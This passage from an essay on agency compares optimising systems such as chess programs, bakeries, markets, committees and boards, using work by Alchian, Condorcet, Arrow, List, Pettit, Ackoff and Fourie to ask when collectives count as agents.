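Any condition that requires self-maintenance excludes a chess program, because winning or losing doesn't affect whether the program keeps running. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this, and say that researchers shouldn't model agency with systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) go further in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*. They think machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency they seem to have reflects that of their makers.

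But where a goal came from tells us little about how well a system will pursue it. A chess program can easily beat the people who wrote it. If its operator decided to delete it after its first defeat, winning would help keep it in existence, but it would play the same moves as before.

A human grandmaster does meet the conditions, but because of processes like breathing and eating, which have little to do with chess. At the board, the grandmaster and the chess program aim at the same result and recover from the same kinds of setback. Self-maintenance matters for working out which of them needs a technician to stay in working order, but not for predicting which will win.

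The conditions don't rule out future machines. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that they don't mention being alive, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. An AI system that earned money, rented its own computers and repaired its own code would come much closer to meeting the conditions, even if its chess-playing part stayed the same.

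## Firms, committees and markets

A firm fits the broad definition of an optimising system if it tends to return to profit after a bad month or the loss of a supplier. Its employees are optimising systems too, but mostly with other targets, such as getting home by six. So we can't explain the firm's tendency to return to profit just by adding up what its employees aim for, and very different processes could produce it.

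### Three ways to tend towards profit

Most economic models assume that firms maximise profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices, as Blume and Easley note in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Suppose a bakery that makes *q* hundred loaves a day earns a daily profit, in pounds, of

100q − 10q² − 160

The bakery makes its highest profit, £90, at 500 loaves. It breaks even at 200 and 800 loaves, and loses money outside that range.

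The owner of one bakery works this out and makes 500 loaves. Another owner *satisfices*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for searching only until one finds something good enough. If £50 a day is good enough, this bakery could settle anywhere between 300 and 700 loaves. A third town has many bakeries of different sizes. No baker there ever adjusts anything, but the bakeries that lose money close, so eventually all those remaining make between 200 and 800 loaves.

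If the bakeries in each group are spread evenly over their range, average output is 500 loaves in all three cases. Someone who saw only the averages might think every baker was maximising.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict a good deal from the third process alone. Firms can survive by making some profit, even if they could make more, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later. If the petrol is moved to another road, some travellers stranded there will start moving again, and the pattern of traffic will change although nobody has changed course.

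Alchian thought that real firms behave less blindly than this. They copy whatever seems to have worked for others, such as a customary mark-up, and sometimes innovate by copying imperfectly. But he doubted that "maximise profits" is a usable instruction when the future is uncertain. If one plan will either make £200 or lose £100, and another will make either £50 or £30, neither is simply more profitable. Which one an owner prefers depends on the owner's attitude to risk. The first baker could calculate the best output only because the formula left nothing uncertain.

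We can tell the three cases apart by disturbing them:

| Disturbance | Maximiser | Satisficer | Bakeries that never adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax of £30 a day on every bakery | Still makes 500 loaves | Searches if it now earns under £50, and settles between 400 and 600 | Those making under 255 or over 745 close |
| A cheap new oven that saves 20p a loaf | Buys it and makes 600 loaves | Carries on as before | No change, unless one of them already has the oven |
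| A mistake that raises output to 900 | Goes back to 500 | Goes back to somewhere between 300 and 700 | That bakery closes |

The maximiser ignores the tax because it costs £30 whatever the output, so 500 loaves is still best. A satisficer who happened to be making 500 loaves would ignore it too, since £60 is still enough, so the oven is the better test. But the oven test works only for a while. If bakeries with the new oven cut their prices by 20p a loaf and the others have to match them, a bakery with an old oven can at best break even. The satisficer then has to look for something better and may well find the oven, while bakeries that never adjust go out of business.

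As the last row of the table shows, the first two bakeries are each optimising systems, but no single bakery in the third town is one with respect to its output, because none recovers from a mistake. The third town's bakeries together are one, provided new ones keep opening, because any that open at an unprofitable size will close. A collective can therefore fit the broad definition even when none of its members do.

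Alchian imagines a rise in wages after which every businessman truthfully says that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. Firms that use less labour per machine now have relatively lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm still ends up using less labour. Asking the owners would not reveal this selection. To detect it, a researcher would have to follow individual firms, including the ones that close.

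Long survival isn't good evidence of skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the two players are level again. The standard formula implies that nearly 80 pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about eight after a thousand. Someone who saw only those pairs might well credit skill for what was due to chance.

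The economist Sidney Winter objected that if firms do the right thing by accident, others won't know what to copy, and that selection is weak where competition is weak. For example, a village's only bakery can probably keep making 250 loaves a day indefinitely, even if a different number would earn more. His objection limits how close to maximum profit we should expect surviving firms to be, but it doesn't affect whether unprofitable firms tend to disappear.

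### A price that nobody aims at

A market price can also return to a target without anyone pursuing it. Suppose that when tomatoes cost *p* pounds a crate, buyers want 100 − 10*p* crates a day and growers offer 10*p*. These amounts are equal at £5. If the price starts at £7, growers offer 70 crates and buyers want only 30, leaving 40 unsold. If growers lower the price by 2p for every unsold crate, it falls to £6.20 the next day, then £5.72, then £5.43. The price settles at £5 even though buyers would like to pay less and growers would like to charge more.

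Now suppose a marketing board with a warehouse has decided that tomatoes should cost £5. In an ordinary week, nobody could tell from the price whether the board was doing anything. But if disease halved the amount growers offered at every price, the market price would settle at £6.67 without intervention. To keep it at £5, the board would sell 25 crates a day from its warehouse, and a stock of 1,000 crates would last 40 days.

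The market resembles the unheated room, whose temperature follows the weather, while the board resembles the thermostat. The board is also much easier to retarget, because its members can vote for a price of £4. To bring the market price down to £4, someone would have to get many people to buy less or sell more.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe this ability as part of being in control. In their definition, a person or group is in control if it can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that are a foregone conclusion. The board meets this standard until its warehouse is empty. The market reliably achieves something but sets no goals, although everyone trading in it sets their own.

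Some markets don't fit even the broad definition. Suppose growers decide how much to plant based on last year's price. After a year at £7, they grow 70 crates, which buyers will take only at £3. The next year they grow 30, and the price goes back to £7. If someone pushes the price to £6, it alternates between £6 and £4 and never returns to its old pattern. But if growers responded half as strongly to the price, each swing would be half the size of the one before, and the price would settle at £5. Whether a market is an optimising system can therefore depend on how strongly its members react, even when their goals are the same.

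### A committee that goes round in circles

Three members of a committee rank three policies as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A committee's majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each member ranks the options consistently. In a committee of three, for example, two members can prefer A to B, two can prefer B to C, and two can prefer C to A. Condorcet presented this paradox in 1785, as List explains in *Social Choice Theory*.

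Suppose the committee votes every month on whether to replace its current policy, and someone always proposes an alternative that can win. If it starts with A, it will switch to C, then to B, then back to A. Flint allows a target set to be a loop of states that a system goes round forever. But if A, B and C are the only options, the committee doesn't qualify as an optimising system, because its loop contains every possible state, as with the idealised clock hand.

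The result changes if there is a fourth policy, D, that every member ranks last. The committee will never choose D itself, and if an outsider imposes it, the committee will soon vote it out and return to the loop. The committee then has a target set of three states in a basin of four, which scores 0.4 bits. With 97 such policies, it would score about 5 bits. So it can be a fairly strong optimising system by this measure and still have no preferred policy among the three it keeps adopting.

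Suppose instead that all three members rank D immediately below A. Majority votes can then take the committee from A to C, from C to B, and from B to D, which every member thinks is worse than A. An outsider who inferred the members' preferences from where the committee ended up would get them wrong.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, satisfies five conditions that all seem reasonable. One alternative to majority voting is the Borda count, which gives an option points for its place on each list. With three options, a first choice earns 2 points and a second choice earns 1, so A, B and C tie on 3 points each. If we add D just below A on every list and award 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, A wins with 6 points, ahead of C with 5 and B with 4. The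 Borda count avoids the loop, but A now wins because of an option that nobody would choose over it. (This breaks one of Arrow's conditions, which is that the group's choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third.)

A committee that needs unanimous agreement would instead keep whichever policy it started with, much as water stays in a capped bottle. Each switch among A, B and C makes at least one member worse off, and that member would veto it. Both committees fail to choose, and Chin and colleagues count an inability to come together and choose goals as one way for a group to lose control. To fix this, the first committee could agree not to reopen a question for a year, while the second would need to make agreement easier.

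### When a group has a mind

A group can also vote itself into a contradiction. Suppose a bakery's board will open a second shop only if there is enough demand and it can borrow the money:

| Member | Is there enough demand? | Can we borrow the money? | Are both true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but the board accepts two statements and denies that both are true. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*, and List (2012) describes it as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox. In practice, the board could tell its bank that both statements are true while telling its builder that they aren't both true.

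Pettit (2023) says in *Five elements of group agency* that the same problem can arise with roughly any method that settles each question only from the members' views on that question. His simplest remedy is to treat each vote as provisional. The members check it against their earlier votes, and if they find a contradiction, they discuss which vote to give up. Whichever they choose, the group will end up with at least one view that most of its members reject, and Pettit thinks it has a mind of its own in this sense.

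Of the eight ways to answer the three questions, four are consistent. A board that follows this procedure can therefore be an optimising system with respect to its own opinions, with a score of one bit. If a careless vote makes the board's views inconsistent, the board restores consistency, whereas one that only counts votes does not. Pettit adds that if nobody will give way, the group may have to dissolve.

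According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), Christian List and Philip Pettit give three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for being an agent. An agent must have beliefs and desires in a broad sense, meaning states that represent how things are and states that motivate it, and the capacity to process both and act on them. The board can meet these conditions, with its recorded judgements as beliefs and its plans as desires. A market price has no beliefs or desires, though the traders do.

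Pettit's requirement for agency is close to the broad definition's. An agent has to pursue its goals across varied circumstances, and he thinks the circumstances must vary more than they do for a sunflower that follows the sun. His example of a group that fails this test is some people on a beach who form a chain into the water to save a drowning child. If a wave knocked one of them over, the others would probably close the gap, so they may well be an optimising system while the rescue lasts. But there is no fact about what they would do as a group if the child were on a crumbling cliff, because, unlike a lifeboat crew, they have no way of making new plans together.

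He also requires members to take part in the group intentionally, each accepting their own role and the roles of others. This separates a firm from an ant colony, whose members act more or less mechanically. Members must also accept a common voice that determines what the group thinks and wants. A group with such a voice can make commitments, since it can't later claim that it was mistaken about its own intentions. The marketing board, for example, can promise to keep tomatoes at £5 until June, which nobody can do on behalf of the market.

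One critic of List and Pettit doubts that treating a group as an agent helps us predict it, because members may vote strategically. Member 1 of the bakery's board, who opposes the shop, could pretend to think demand is too low. The board would then consistently decide against the shop, but its official view of demand would reflect Member 1's opposition to the shop. To predict that view, we would need to know the members' aims as well as the board's earlier decisions. The objection is a good one for small, divided boards but weaker for a large firm with settled routines, where knowing that the firm plans to open 50 shops may help us more than knowing what any one director privately wants.

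### Organisations

Ackoff gives four conditions for a system to be an organisation. It must contain at least two purposeful members who share a purpose, and divide the work towards it among its parts. The parts must be able to respond to one another, by observation or communication. At least one part must exercise control, which means deciding what the system should achieve, comparing this with what it has achieved and correcting any difference. A telephone company's staff meet these conditions, but its wires and switchboards do not.

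The first condition is his main distinction between organisations and organisms. Both are purposeful in his sense, but an organism's parts, such as the heart, have no will of their own.

He also claims that every system shows either more variety of behaviour than its parts or less. His pair of devices for closing the windows and lighting the furnace can do more together than either can alone. In his example of less variety, one device turns on the lights when a room is too dark, and another turns them off when the room is brighter than a set level, which the lights always exceed. Either device alone would keep the room in an acceptable state, but together they make the lights flicker endlessly. His human example is a committee that can't agree, and so can't act even though each member could act alone. He says an organism must show more variety than its parts, while an organisation may show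 more or less.

The claim is not entirely clear, because a system can gain variety in one respect and lose it in another. A board can buy a company that no director could afford, but it may fail to agree on a choice that any director could make alone. Ackoff gives no rule for deciding which kinds of behaviour to count.

His conditions and Pettit's disagree in both directions:

| Collective | Broad definition | Group agent for Pettit | Organisation for Ackoff |
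|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato market that settles at £5 | Yes | No | No |
| Two people starting a stalled car, one pushing and one at the wheel | Yes, if they keep trying | No, if they have no plan beyond the car | Yes |
| Prisoners forced to build a house | Yes | Yes, if they knowingly play their parts in a lasting group | No |
| Board that checks its votes for consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ackoff uses the stalled car as an example of dividing work, and says that the two people form an organisation. For Pettit, they would be like the rescuers on the beach. The disagreement is reversed for prisoners. Ackoff excludes them because they don't share the purpose, whereas Pettit says that members may take part unwillingly, as long as they know what they are contributing to. The broad definition treats the prisoners just like Flint's willing building crew, since both rebuild a wall that someone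 has knocked down, although the prisoners would stop if the guards left.

### Describing collectives by dimensions

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, avoids a single scale or list of types. The typology asks whether agency is moral or legal, whether it is individual or collective, and whether whatever has it is human or non-human. Legal agency is the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting, while moral agency depends on intentions. The three questions give eight combinations, which Fourie sorts by how widely people accept them:

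| Who or what has the agency | Legal | Moral |
|---|---|---|
| One human being | Conventional | Conventional |
| A group of human beings, such as a nation | Contested | Contested |
| A non-human collective, such as a corporation | Conventional | Contested |
| A non-human individual, such as an animal or an AI system | Controversial | Controversial |

Keeping the dimensions apart lets us answer one question without settling the others. A corporation can sign a contract and be liable for breaking it, whether or not it has a conscience. Fourie wants to leave room for the same possibility with AI systems, whose actions may be hard to trace to a particular person. The categories are not perfectly tidy, since animals appear under both collective and individual legal agency, even though a single dog is not a collective.

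The contested entries reflect an old dispute, which Fourie reviews. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's internal decision structure, meaning its organisation chart and its rules for reaching decisions, turns the acts of individuals into an act of the corporation. List (2021) likewise holds that corporations, courts and states can function as goal-directed agents. According to Fourie, he means this literally, because social scientists couldn't otherwise make sense of what these bodies do. Manuel Velasquez replied to earlier defenders of this view that actions always originate in a corporation's members. He argued that only the members have conscious minds, so we can only talk "as if" the corporation had intentions. H. D. Lewis had argued in 1948 that only individuals act and are responsible for what they do.

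Both sides could agree that if a firm gradually replaced all its staff, the new people would probably carry on with the old plan, because the contracts, budgets and reporting lines would remain. French could say that the corporation had kept its intention, and Velasquez that the new members had adopted it. They would still disagree about whom to blame if the plan was criminal, and the typology is useful for stating that disagreement precisely.

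The table is less useful for predicting behaviour, because none of its dimensions describes how a system responds to disturbance. If the calculating bakery and the satisficing bakery are both companies, they have the same profile, although only one of them will buy the new oven. The tomato market has no obvious place in the table, since it can't sign a contract or form an intention.
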